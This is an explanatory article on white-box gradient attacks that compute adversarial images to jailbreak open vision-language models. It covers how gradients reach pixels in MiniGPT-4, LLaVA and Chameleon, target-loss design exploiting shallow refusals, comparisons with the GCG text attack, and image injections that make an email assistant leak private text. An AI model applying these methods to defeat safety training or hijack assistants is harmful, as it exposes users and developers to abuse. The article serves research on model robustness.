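# White-box gradient attacks on open vision-language models: how projected gradient descent on an image can undo safety training

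## Vision-language models, safety training and attackers who hold the weights

A large vision-language model (LVLM) is a language model that takes images as well as text and answers in text. Developers train most of these models to refuse certain requests. Since 2023, researchers have shown that a specially computed image can undo that training, so that the model answers requests it would otherwise refuse. Such an image is easiest to compute with a copy of the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, because an attacker can use them to calculate how each pixel affects the probability of any given answer. The usual method, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly makes small changes to all the pixels to make a chosen answer more probable, while keeping the image within set limits.

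### Token probabilities and refusals

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. A program picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the earlier ones already in place. Schlarmann and Hein (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, write this for an image $x$ and an answer $y$ of $L$ tokens as

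$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{l=1}^{L} p(y_l \mid y_{<l}, x)$$

where $y_{<l}$ stands for all the tokens before the $l$-th. Suppose a model looks at a photograph and gives the three tokens of "a brown dog" the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.9. The whole answer then has probability 0.162. If a change to the photograph lifts the middle figure to 0.5, the answer rises to 0.27. Every factor in the product depends on the image, so every factor is open to this kind of pressure.

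Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) point out in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* that a model trained only to continue internet text follows instructions badly and reproduces the bias and profanity of its sources. Developers correct this mainly in two ways. In instruction tuning, they train the model further on pairs of instructions and good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they build a second model that predicts which answers people prefer, and adjust the language model towards those answers. "Safety training" here means the part of this work that teaches a model to refuse.

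Safety training changes the probabilities of a model's possible answers. Given a forbidden request, the trained model puts most of its probability on the opening words of a refusal. The softmax never gives any token a probability of exactly zero, so a compliant answer is unlikely but still possible. Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023) accordingly treat refusal as a rate in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*. For their main illustration, they drew 100 answers to each instruction and counted by hand how often the model refused. A jailbreak is an input that makes a safety-trained model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Carlini and colleagues observe that current safety training does not specifically account for inputs optimised to defeat it.

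### What the image input adds

In an LVLM, a vision encoder turns an image into lists of numbers, and a trained connector converts them into a form the language model accepts. An attacker can therefore alter the image as well as the text. Images are more convenient to attack because a pixel's brightness can be changed slightly, while an attack on text has to try substituting tokens, since no token lies halfway between "cat" and "dog". Stored pixels have only 256 levels per colour, but the levels are close enough together that an attacker can treat them as continuous during the computation and round the results at the end.

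Qi and colleagues call the image input a weak link both for this reason and because it has so many possible values. In MiniGPT-4, one of the models they attacked, a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels takes up 32 token positions. Such an image has about $10^{362507}$ possible values, compared with $10^{128}$ for 32 words from a dictionary of ten thousand. This difference in size explains less than the continuity does, because a large space helps attackers only if they can search it. A more informative comparison is that optimising text for the same goal took roughly 12 times as much computation as optimising an image.

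Adding vision may also damage the safety training itself. *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models* (Ye, Rong and colleagues, 2025) describes how further training on image tasks, without safety examples, can make a language model lose some of its earlier refusals. This could apply to LLaVA, because Liu, Li and colleagues updated the language model's weights when they built it (*Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2023). It cannot explain failures in MiniGPT-4, because Zhu, Chen and colleagues trained only a connecting layer and left the language model's weights unchanged (*MiniGPT-4*, 2023).

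### Adversarial examples, from malware filters to chatbots

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the research back more than a decade, to work on classifiers that used no deep learning. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first appeared in 2013) describes an early gradient attack on filters for malicious PDF files. The attack altered a file by following the gradient of the filter's suspicion score downhill, and moved the file back to the edge of the permitted region whenever it strayed too far from the original. Attacks on large vision-language models still use this basic method.

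The term "adversarial example" comes from image classification. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for the smallest change $r$ to a photograph $x$ that makes a classifier assign a wrong label $l$ to $x + r$. The paper shows photographs that AlexNet classified correctly next to copies with changes that are hard to see. AlexNet labelled every copy an ostrich. A test on handwritten digits showed that the direction of the change matters far more than its size. With pixel values running from 0 to 1, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, but a classifier still got 51% of them right. Computed changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced its accuracy to zero.

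Why should tiny changes do so much? Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave an answer that needs only addition. Take a toy model that multiplies each pixel value by a weight and sums the results. Shift every pixel by the same small amount $\epsilon$, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. If there are $n$ pixel values and the weights have average size $m$, the sum grows by

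$$\epsilon \, m \, n$$

For a 224 by 224 colour image, $n$ is 150,528. If $m$ is 0.01 and $\epsilon$ is 1/255, one step of brightness, each shift moves the sum by about 0.00004. All of them together move it by about 5.9, although no pixel has changed visibly. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, although not linear, behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen, and the success of a simple one-step attack built on that assumption supported their argument. Theorists still study the cause, for instance in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

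A classifier picks from a fixed list, so an attacker can at worst make it give a wrong label. An LVLM can produce any text, so Carlini and colleagues look for inputs that cause harmful behaviour in general, where the older work looked for misclassification. This wider aim makes success harder to measure, because deciding whether a paragraph is harmful takes more judgement than checking a label. Carlini and colleagues searched the output for words on a list. Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Image Hijacks*, read the answers to their jailbreak tests themselves, so the two papers' success rates measure different things.

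### How much the attacker can see

An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and architecture, so they can run the whole model and compute gradients from the output text back to the image's pixels.

Encoder-only access is more limited. Many LVLMs reuse a public vision encoder, often one from OpenAI's CLIP family, so an attacker may have the encoder but not the rest of the model. The attacker can alter a picture of a cat until the encoder's output resembles its output for a lighthouse, hoping that the language model will then describe a lighthouse. But the attacker can't compute the probability that the model assigns to any word. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024) call this case "gray-box" in *A Survey of Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, but Ye and colleagues use the same term for an attacker who knows the architecture and has no gradients, so "encoder-only" is less ambiguous.

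An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and read the outputs. They can estimate gradients from many queries, or build the image on a different model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the target. The second approach dates back to the PDF attack, where Biggio and colleagues included an attacker with limited knowledge who trains a substitute classifier and attacks that instead.

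### The user and the third party

An adversarial image might help a user get an answer that the developer has ruled out, or help a third party harm an honest user. As an example of the second, Bailey and colleagues imagine a personal assistant that reads its owner's email and browses the web for them. Somebody places an image on a web page, and when the assistant loads the page, the image makes it recommend a malicious link or email the owner's private text to a stranger.

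Carlini and colleagues note that the malicious user does not need stealth. Only that user will see the image, so it can look like coloured static. A third party's image should look like an ordinary photograph, because static would make the person who sees it suspicious. Researchers control how visible the changes are with a perturbation budget, the largest change they allow to any pixel value. Schlarmann and Hein used budgets of 1/255 and 4/255 because they were concerned with attacks on honest users, and remarked that the budgets of 16/255 and above in Qi and colleagues' work suit a malicious user better.

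Even a third-party attacker sometimes doesn't need to hide the changes to an image. If an assistant works from screenshots and its owner is not watching, the attacker's harder problem is controlling only part of the screen. Bailey and colleagues tested square patches for this case, some in a fixed position and some that moved. They also tested jailbreaks under small perturbation budgets, though they said the unlimited case is the relevant one for a user who controls the input. Such a user has nothing to hide, so the budget in a jailbreak experiment is best read as a measure of how little change is enough.

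### Why white-box access is realistic

Schlarmann and Hein point out that attackers have white-box access to any open-source model. Ye and colleagues write that white-box settings typically belong to controlled research, which is fair for closed commercial models, but the models in this literature are generally built from public components and released openly. Zhu and colleagues joined Vicuna, a public language model, to the public vision components of an earlier system, BLIP-2, using a single layer that took about ten hours to train on four graphics processors. They published the code and the trained model. LLaVA combines Vicuna with a CLIP encoder, and its developers released the data, code and weights.

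A user who runs a private copy of the model has little need for an adversarial image, because they can retrain the model to stop refusing. The image is useful when a company runs an open model inside its own product. The attacker cannot retrain the company's copy, but can download the same weights, use them to compute an image, and upload it to the product. A third-party attacker is in the same position, because the copy under attack belongs to the victim or the victim's supplier.

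How much this matters depends on how good open models are. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average between January and May 2026 (*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, May 2026). Under their lenient test, an open model has caught up with an older closed one if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of statistical resamplings of the scores. When they required a higher score outright, the lag grew to six months. They say the true gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and closed laboratories do not always release their best systems. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

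None of these figures is specific to vision. The closest comparison is a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture, by Aiden Ament and Greg Burnham, on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, which found a lag of about seven months. Even if the true lag is twice the four-month figure, an attacker can download a model well under a year behind the closed frontier.

### The papers of 2023

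Attacks on LVLMs developed within a few months. Qi and colleagues put their paper online shortly before Carlini and colleagues did. They optimised one image against a small set of derogatory sentences and found, to their surprise, that it also weakened refusals on unrelated requests in three open models, MiniGPT-4, LLaVA and InstructBLIP. Carlini and colleagues asked whether safety training survives worst-case inputs of any kind. The text attacks of the time mostly failed against Vicuna, but they also failed in tests where the researchers knew that a working input existed, so the failures were poor evidence of safety. Image attacks succeeded easily. At the same time, Schlarmann and Hein studied attacks on honest users and made OpenFlamingo, an open reimplementation of the Flamingo model, caption photographs with sentences they had chosen. In September, Bailey and colleagues followed with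 images that steer LLaVA's answers whatever the user asks, including one meant to make it answer as though the Eiffel Tower stood in Rome.

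## The path from pixels to output text

In both MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA, the connector converts the vision encoder's feature vectors into image embeddings, which are vectors of the same length as the language model's word embeddings. The language model processes these image embeddings as part of its prompt. An attacker who has the weights can compute a gradient back through this path, from the output text to the pixels.

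### How MiniGPT-4 processes an image

A computer stores a 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph as 150,528 numbers. MiniGPT-4's encoder, a public network called EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14, cuts the photograph into a 16 by 16 grid of patches, each 14 by 14 pixels. It turns each of the 256 patches into a vector and adds one more vector for the image as a whole. These 257 vectors pass through a stack of layers that mix information between them using an operation called attention. By the end, every vector depends to some extent on every pixel.

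The next component is the Q-Former, short for Querying Transformer. Li, Li and colleagues (2023) designed it in *BLIP-2* to pick out the visual information that a language model can use and drop the rest. It contains 32 learned vectors of 768 numbers each, called queries. The queries draw information from the encoder's features through attention, and the output is always 32 vectors, whatever the size of the image. A linear layer then multiplies each output vector by a matrix to give it the length of a word embedding, which is 4,096 numbers in the 7-billion-parameter version of Vicuna.

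MiniGPT-4 places the resulting 32 image embeddings in Vicuna's chat format, between the marker that opens the user's turn and the user's text. Vicuna can draw on all 32 embeddings when it generates each token of its answer, so each token's probability depends on the image.

Attack papers disagree about which of these parts the developers trained. Carlini and colleagues write that a section of the Q-Former was fine-tuned. Zhu and colleagues, who built the model, report that they trained only the linear layer and kept the encoder, the Q-Former and Vicuna frozen, meaning their weights did not change. When they fine-tuned the Q-Former in a variant of the model, accuracy on a set of questions about images fell from 58.2% to 52.1%. Removing the Q-Former lowered it much less, to 56.9%.

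### How LLaVA differs

LLaVA's encoder, CLIP ViT-L/14, also cuts a 224 by 224 image into 256 patches, and it gives each patch a vector of 1,024 numbers. The original connector is a single matrix $W$. Liu and colleagues write the features as $Z$ and the image embeddings as $H$, so that

$$H = W \cdot Z$$

Nothing compresses the list of patches, so the language model receives 256 image embeddings, eight times as many as in MiniGPT-4. The later LLaVA-1.5 takes images of 336 by 336 pixels and replaces the matrix with a small two-layer network, as *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026) describes. An image of that size has 24 by 24 patches, which makes 576 embeddings.

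Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA in two stages, keeping the CLIP encoder frozen in both. They trained only $W$ in the first stage, then $W$ and Vicuna together in the second. When Qi and colleagues built their own LLaVA on LLaMA-2-13B-Chat, they instead kept the language model frozen to preserve the safety training Meta had given it through instruction tuning and RLHF.

| | MiniGPT-4 | Original LLaVA | LLaVA in Qi and colleagues |
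|---|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder | EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14, frozen | CLIP ViT-L/14, frozen | CLIP ViT-L/14, frozen |
| Connector | Q-Former, frozen, and linear layer, trained | Linear layer, trained | Linear layer, trained |
| Language model | Vicuna, frozen | Vicuna, trained further | LLaMA-2-13B-Chat, frozen |
| Image embeddings (224 by 224 pixels) | 32 | 256 | 256 |

The name "LLaVA" therefore covers models that were trained differently. Carlini and colleagues attacked a version in which training on images had already changed Vicuna's weights and may have weakened some refusals. Qi and colleagues' version uses the language model exactly as Meta released it, so if an image defeats its refusals, earlier damage to the weights can't be the reason.

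### From the loss to a single pixel

The attacker starts from a loss, a number that falls as the chosen answer becomes more probable. They want to know the gradient, which lists how fast the loss would rise or fall if each pixel value were raised slightly.

The chain rule of calculus gives the gradient one component at a time. For each component, there is a table that records how much each output number changes when each input number changes slightly. Such a table is called a Jacobian. Write $x$ for the pixels, $Z$ for the encoder's features, $Q$ for the Q-Former's output, $H$ for the image embeddings and $\mathcal{L}$ for the loss, each laid out as one long list of numbers. For MiniGPT-4,

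$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial H} \cdot \frac{\partial H}{\partial Q} \cdot \frac{\partial Q}{\partial Z} \cdot \frac{\partial Z}{\partial x}$$

The factor on the far left describes the language model, and the others describe the linear layer, the Q-Former and the encoder. For LLaVA the product is shorter, because there is no Q-Former:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial H} \cdot \frac{\partial H}{\partial Z} \cdot \frac{\partial Z}{\partial x}$$

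In the original LLaVA, the middle factor is the matrix $W$, repeated for each patch, and is the same for every image. The Jacobians of the encoder and the language model depend on the image, so the attacker has to recompute the gradient after every change to the pixels.

Suppose an attacker wants the model to call the brown dog a cat, and that brightening one pixel by one unit raises feature A by 0.5 and feature B by 1. The connector multiplies A by −2 and B by 0.4 and adds the results to get one number in an image embedding. Raising that number by one unit changes the loss by −0.3, because "cat" becomes more likely. The route through A contributes 0.5 × (−2) × (−0.3) = 0.3, and the route through B contributes 1 × 0.4 × (−0.3) = −0.12. The total is 0.18, so brightening the pixel would raise the loss, and the attacker should darken it. Multiplying the Jacobians computes this sum over every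 route for all 150,528 pixel values at once.

Software computes the gradient without storing any of these tables in full. The table linking the pixels to the Q-Former's output alone would have 24,576 rows and 150,528 columns, or about 3.7 billion entries. The software starts at the loss and works backwards, multiplying one list of numbers by each component's Jacobian in turn. Developers also use this procedure, called backpropagation, to train neural networks. One backward pass takes only a few times as much computation as running the model forwards.

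The Q-Former's compression offers little protection, even though Vicuna receives only those 24,576 numbers about an image with 150,528 pixel values. There are therefore at least 125,952 independent directions in which a small change to the pixels has almost no effect on the language model's input. Much of a random change would lie along these directions, but almost none of the gradient does, because it contains only directions that change the loss.

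### Frozen and closed components

Gradients can pass through the frozen parts of MiniGPT-4, which make up most of the model. Training doesn't update a frozen component's weights, but the component's output still depends on its input in the same way. Zhu and colleagues relied on this to train the linear layer. That layer comes before Vicuna, so they had to pass gradients backwards through the whole of the frozen Vicuna to reach it. They could stop at the linear layer because nothing earlier in the path needed updating. An attacker continues backwards through the Q-Former and the encoder to the pixels.

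An attack changes the image's pixels and keeps the model's weights fixed, the reverse of training. Zhu and colleagues describe the output of their linear layer as a soft prompt, a prompt made of vectors instead of words. Qi and colleagues took their attack from research on prompt tuning, which adapts a frozen language model to a task by optimising a soft prompt, and they call the two procedures "technically identical". One difference is that the attacker can use only vectors that some image produces, whereas prompt tuning can use any vectors.

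An attacker can't compute the full gradient if any component is closed, because the gradient is a product that includes a factor from each one. Access to the encoder alone leaves out the factors for the connector and the language model. If only the encoder is closed, the attacker can work out which embeddings would help but not how to make an image that produces them. The connector is tiny compared with the other components, but an attacker who had CLIP and Vicuna without $W$ could not tell what Vicuna receives for any given image feature.

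White-box access also has to include details such as the chat format and any fixed instructions that the product adds to the prompt, because the gradient depends on them. The attacker also needs software that tracks derivatives through every step. Carlini and colleagues built a version of each model that was differentiable from the pixels to the scores for the output tokens.

### Resizing, padding and rounding

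Before an image reaches the encoder, a program usually resizes it to 224 by 224 or 336 by 336 pixels. Image-loading software often does this outside the part of the program that tracks derivatives, so the gradient stops at the resized image. An attacker can easily fix this, because common resizing methods compute each new pixel as a weighted average of nearby old ones. This operation is linear, so its Jacobian is constant and the attacker can add it to the product as one more factor. Optimising an image that already has the right size is even simpler.

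Resizing can do more harm to a finished adversarial image. Suppose the image is twice as wide and twice as high as the encoder needs, and resizing averages each block of four pixels into one. If the attacker has brightened two of the four and darkened the other two by the same amount, the average doesn't change and that part of the attack disappears. An attacker can allow for this if they know the resizing method, but may otherwise lose much of the attack's effect.

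LLaVA-1.5 pipelines may also pad an image to a square first, as *OnceSelect* (2026) does. A photograph twice as wide as it is high then fills only half of the encoder's input. The rest is padding, which the attacker cannot control.

Rounding to the 256 stored colour levels blocks the gradient mathematically as well as in software. A slight change to a value usually rounds back to the same level, so the derivative of rounding is zero almost everywhere, and including it in the product would make the whole gradient zero. Attackers therefore leave the rounding until the end, where it usually does little damage to the attack. In the toy model from Goodfellow and colleagues' argument, shifting every pixel by one level in the harmful direction moved the sum by about 5.9. Rounding shifts each pixel by up to half a level, but in directions unrelated to the weights, so the shifts mostly cancel and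 typically change the sum by about 0.004.

The approximation is worst when the perturbation budget is very small. With a budget of 1/255, the smallest that Schlarmann and Hein used, a stored pixel value can only stay the same or move one level up or down.

### Why gradients are less useful for text

A language model turns each input token into a vector by looking it up in a table with one row per token. The model is differentiable from that vector onwards, so an attacker can compute how the loss would change if the vector moved a little. They can't act on this directly, because a user submits text, which can only select rows already in the table.

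If word vectors had only one number each, with "cat" at 1 and "dog" at 4, and the loss were lowest at 2.5, gradient steps starting from "cat" would soon reach 2.5, where there is no word. The attacker would have to go back to "cat" or jump to "dog", and the slope at 1 would be a poor guide to the loss at 4. Real word vectors have thousands of dimensions, but the difficulty is the same because a gradient is reliable only for small changes, and replacing a word is a large change.

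Text attacks use the gradient to estimate which replacement tokens look promising. They then run the model on many of these candidates to measure the actual loss, keep the best and repeat. Checking the candidates takes most of the compute. For an image, one forward and one backward pass give a usable direction for changing all the pixels at once.

### Comparing image and text attacks

Qi and colleagues compared image and text attacks on MiniGPT-4 by replacing the 32 image embeddings with 32 text tokens. They optimised the tokens with a substitution search of this type, using the same target sentences and number of steps as for the images, and put no limit on how strange the text could look. The search took roughly twelve times as much computation but ended with a higher loss than any of the image attacks, including the one with the tightest budget, 16/255.

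The difference in the model's behaviour was less consistent. Qi and colleagues gave the model 1,225 text openings from a benchmark designed to provoke toxic continuations and scored the results automatically. Outputs were toxic 34.8% of the time with an ordinary image, 53.6% with the 16/255 adversarial image, 54.8% with the adversarial text and 66.0% with an image under no pixel limit. By this measure the text was about as effective as the most constrained image, despite its higher loss. On 40 harmful instructions that the researchers checked by hand, the text raised the success rate in three of four categories but lowered it from 50.1% to 24.0% for violence and crime. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that images are easier to optimise, but weaker evidence about how much more harm they cause.

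Carlini and colleagues studied the same difference using text attacks. They tested whether ARCA and GBDA, two of the best text attacks of early 2023, could make a model output a chosen toxic phrase by inserting up to 30 tokens into the user's message. At best, ARCA succeeded in 84% of cases on GPT-2, an old model without safety training, but in only 8% on Vicuna. GBDA's best results were 16% on GPT-2 and 1% on Vicuna. Either Vicuna's safety training worked well against such attacks, or the attacks were too weak to test it.

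The researchers tested the attacks on puzzles they knew had solutions. They started with text that almost always has the same continuation, such as "Barack", which GPT-2 nearly always follows with "Obama". They then tried huge numbers of short token sequences in front of each text, looking for one that produced a very rare continuation. For example, putting "The first name [" before "Barack" makes a closing bracket likely after it. When they found such a sequence, they ran the attacks on the same text with the same rare continuation as the target, accepting any sequence that produced it. ARCA solved 11.1% of the puzzles and GBDA 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens, the figures rose to only 30.6% and 9.5%.

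These failures can't be due to robustness, because every puzzle had at least one solution. The researchers used only GPT-2, since testing so many sequences on a larger model would have taken too much compute, and they argue that attacks that fail on an easy model are unlikely to do better on a safety-trained one. The puzzles are harder than a typical jailbreak in one respect, because each requires a specific token with a probability of about one in a million, while a jailbreak succeeds with any of many compliant answers. The low scores therefore don't measure how hard it is to jailbreak a model with text.

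Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better text attack might make safety-trained models produce harmful output, partly because image attacks had already proved that embeddings with this effect exist. This doesn't prove that a text with the same effect exists, because an image embedding can lie at a point that matches no token in the embedding table. Qi and colleagues cautioned that no theorem shows images are easier to attack than text, and that better search methods might make text attacks equally effective.

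Within weeks, in the summer of 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues released a better method called GCG (greedy coordinate gradient). It adds a string of tokens to a request and improves the string by the same cycle of shortlisting and checking, with hundreds of candidates at each step. In *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models* (2024), Rando, Korevaar and colleagues ran GCG against Chameleon-7B, a safety-trained model from Meta that accepts images and text. They used 80 harmful requests from a public benchmark, with one automatic judge to identify unsafe answers and another to detect refusals. The model gave unsafe answers to 2.5% of the requests without an attack and to 63.8% with 20 extra tokens from GCG, so the conjecture was correct for at least one model.

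Rando and colleagues also estimated the compute needed for image and text attacks on this model. Successful attacks of both kinds took around 100 steps. At each step, an image attack processes 1,024 image tokens once forwards and once backwards, while GCG processes only 20 tokens but needs 512 forward passes to check its candidates. If a backward pass takes three times as much compute as a forward one, the image attack needs the equivalent of 400,000 token computations and GCG needs 1,060,000, a ratio of about 2.6. This is much smaller than the factor of 12 that Qi and colleagues found. The two studies used different models and text attacks, and Rando and colleagues had not tuned either method for speed, so neither ratio may hold in other settings.

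### Models that convert images into discrete tokens

Chameleon is an early-fusion model, which means its developers trained it from scratch on images and text together. It has no connector like LLaVA's. A separate network converts an image into 1,024 vectors of 256 numbers each, and a step called quantisation replaces each vector with the closest entry in a fixed list, the codebook. Each entry has its own token, so an image becomes a sequence of 1,024 tokens, which the language model looks up in a table as it does with words.

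Quantisation rounds vectors the way pixel values are rounded, but much more coarsely and in the middle of the model. If the codebook had entries at 0, 1 and 2, vectors at 1.3 and 1.4 would both become 1, while a vector at 1.6 would become 2. The derivative is zero except where the output jumps between entries, and there it doesn't exist. The chain rule multiplies by this zero, so the whole gradient is zero, even for an attacker who has every weight. Attacking an image therefore becomes a discrete problem, like attacking text.

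The language model can only look up tokens and cannot process a vector from before quantisation, so an attack cannot ignore this step and round at the end, as it can with pixels. Rando and colleagues therefore trained a small network, which they call a tokenizer shortcut, to approximate quantisation smoothly. During the attack, the image's vectors go through the shortcut and into the language model, which makes the path from the loss to the pixels differentiable again. The idea comes from 2018 work on image classifiers, in which Athalye and colleagues showed that even a rough approximation of quantisation gives gradients good enough to guide an attack.

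The team built two versions of the shortcut. The embedding shortcut converts each image vector directly into the kind of vector the language model would receive after the table lookup. The one-hot shortcut instead gives every token in the vocabulary a probability, and the language model receives an average of the tokens' vectors weighted by those probabilities. If one token has a probability of 0.9, the average lies close to that token's vector.

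Rando and colleagues optimised a separate image for each of the 80 requests. They tested the images twice, once with the shortcut in place and once with Chameleon's normal quantisation.

| Share of requests with an unsafe answer | Shortcut in place | Normal quantisation |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding shortcut | 70.0% | 0.0% |
| One-hot shortcut | 71.3% | 47.5% |

The difference probably arises because the embedding shortcut gives the optimisation more freedom. It can output almost any vector, including vectors far from any real token's. An image that depends on such vectors loses its effect once quantisation replaces them with real tokens. The one-hot shortcut can output only mixtures of real tokens. If an image relies on a mixture of 60% one token and 40% another, quantisation may keep the larger part and discard the rest, which weakens the image's effect without always eliminating it.

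The network used for the one-hot shortcut learned its task so well that it gave nearly all the probability to a single token, which made it almost as flat as real quantisation. To get useful gradients, the researchers had to spread the probabilities out artificially. Without this, the attack succeeded 12.9% of the time with the shortcut in place and never under normal quantisation. With too much spreading, the images also failed on the real model, presumably because the mixtures no longer resembled any single token.

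The attacker in the earlier example downloads an open model and uploads an image to a company's copy. That copy has no shortcut, so only the results under normal quantisation matter to this attacker. This changes the comparison with GCG, a text attack that produces ordinary tokens and needs no shortcut. Rando and colleagues report that images outperform GCG by 71.3% to 63.8% when the model has the shortcut, but the difference is 6 requests out of 80 and could easily be chance. Against Chameleon as Meta released it, GCG was stronger, working on 51 requests while the best images worked on 38.

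The results with the shortcut in place also apply to an unusual attacker, who can change how the model runs but still attacks it through an image. Rando and colleagues also tested a more direct method available to such an attacker: finding a direction in the model's internal activations that is associated with refusal, and subtracting it while the model runs. This produced unsafe answers to 81.3% of the requests without any optimised image.

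One series of experiments on one model isn't enough to establish how much protection quantisation gives. Rando and colleagues describe their attack as a first attempt and found that its success varied drastically with their choice of settings, so a closer approximation of quantisation might make it succeed more often. They also expected more developers to adopt early fusion. In Chameleon, however, the obstacle to the gradient is the codebook. Early fusion alone would not stop the gradient, since a model can learn from images and text together and still process image patches as continuous vectors.

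## What the attacker maximises

Attacks on models such as MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA generally maximise the probability of a target text that the attacker has written in advance. The choice of target largely determines whether the image affects the model's answer to one question or many. It also affects whether the model goes on to do what the attacker wanted after producing the target.

### The loss

Write $x$ for the image, $q$ for the user's text and $y$ for a target of $L$ tokens. The loss is the negative logarithm of the target's probability:

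$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\log p(y \mid x, q) = -\sum_{l=1}^{L} \log p(y_l \mid y_{<l}, x, q)$$

The logarithm turns the product of token probabilities into a sum with one term per token. A token with probability 1 adds nothing, and a very unlikely token adds a lot. The logarithm also helps in practice, because the probability of a long text can be too small for a computer to store, while the sum of logarithms is an ordinary number. Developers use the same loss, usually called cross-entropy, to train language models.

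Suppose a photograph shows a sunny beach, the user asks about the weather, and the attacker wants the model to answer "It is snowing". With invented probabilities, and treating each word as one token, the loss before and after some changes to the pixels might be:

| Token | Probability before | Loss before | Probability after | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.6 | 0.51 |
| is | 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.8 | 0.22 |
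| snowing | 0.001 | 6.91 | 0.2 | 1.61 |
| Whole target | 0.0004 | 7.82 | 0.096 | 2.34 |

Before the attack, "snowing" accounts for 88% of the loss. Raising its probability from 0.001 to 0.01 would make the whole target ten times as likely, although the word itself would still be very unlikely. Raising the probability of "It" from 0.5 to 1 would only double the target's probability.

The gradient has the same bias towards unlikely tokens. If a target token has probability $p$, a small increase in its score before the softmax lowers the loss at a rate of $1 - p$. The rate is 0.999 for "snowing", which has probability 0.001, and 0.2 for "is", which has probability 0.8. The early changes to the image therefore mostly raise the probability of the least likely target tokens.

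### Teacher forcing

An attacker can get all three probabilities from a single run of the model, using a method called teacher forcing. They place "It is snowing" after the user's question, as if the model had already written it, and read off the model's prediction at each position. The probability of "snowing" is therefore calculated with "It is" before it, even if the model would have begun its own answer with "The".

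Carlini and colleagues wanted the model to use a harmful word anywhere in its answer, but they fixed only the first few tokens of the answer, which needed just one forward pass. To compute a gradient for the full goal directly, they would have had to generate an answer one token at a time, then work backwards through a separate run of the model for every token. They would also have had no single correct text to score, because many different answers would have met the goal.

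For a fixed target, teacher forcing gives the exact probability that the model writes the target under ordinary sampling. *Attention Hijacking* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an efficient alternative to computing gradients through text the model generates. That calculation takes more compute, and an attacker needs it only to score whatever text the model happens to produce.

A low loss doesn't guarantee that the target appears. Many programs always choose the most probable token, as Carlini and colleagues' did. Suppose the three target tokens have probabilities 0.3, 0.99 and 0.99, and another token has probability 0.6 in the first position. The loss is only 1.22, but the program chooses the other token and never writes the target. If each target token had probability 0.6, the loss would be higher, at 1.53, but the program would write the target every time. Researchers therefore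 have to test an image by generating answers with it.

### The opening of an answer

Carlini and colleagues used only the first words of a particular harmful response as their target. Bailey and colleagues chose a milder target for their jailbreaks, an opening that agrees to the request and restates it without any of the harmful content. In both cases the attacker relies on the model to continue in the same way. Carlini and colleagues report that once a model has begun with harmful text, it keeps producing it without further help.

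This works partly because language models learn to continue text plausibly, and an offer to explain something usually comes before an explanation. Safety training leaves this tendency largely in place. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) introduced the term "shallow safety alignment" for training that mainly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens of an answer. In one of its experiments, making a simple refusal more likely at the start of answers made a model without safety training about as safe as one with it.

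Suppose a developer has trained a model to refuse questions about cake. It nearly always begins with "Sorry" and gives "Here" a probability of only 0.005. After "Here", though, the model behaves much as it did before the training, and gives each of the other tokens in "Here is a cake recipe" a probability of 0.9. The loss for these five tokens is 5.72, and 5.30 of that comes from "Here". An image that makes "Here" likely therefore removes most of the loss, and the model may go on to write the recipe itself, although the attacker never included it in the target.

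*Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) likewise treats the first few tokens as decisive for the safety of the whole response, and notes that text attacks such as GCG target these tokens while several defences protect them. *ShallowDefend* (2026) applies this description to today's language models and proposes moving the safety decision elsewhere. Its model first writes an assessment of the request, then a decision that controls the answer. Safety training changed this model's probabilities throughout the assessment, most of all around the decision, and had little effect on the tokens after it. An agreeable opening would therefore come after the part that training changed most. This measurement alone doesn't show that the model could withstand an image optimised against the assessment.

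Forcing a model to begin with the target text does not always make the rest of its answer harmful. In their text experiments, Carlini and colleagues found a few cases where Vicuna's output contained the target insult, followed immediately by a statement that it was a joke or that the language was inappropriate. Their word-list check counted these answers as successes.

### A set of sentences with no prompt

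The target can also consist of many separate texts. Qi and colleagues used 66 derogatory sentences about a gender, a race and humanity as a whole. They added up the loss for each sentence $y_i$ given only the image:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{66} \log p(y_i \mid x)$$

The formula has no $q$ because the researchers optimised the image without a user request and added requests only when they tested it. None of the target sentences was an answer to those requests or an agreement to answer them, so it isn't obvious why the image should make the model comply.

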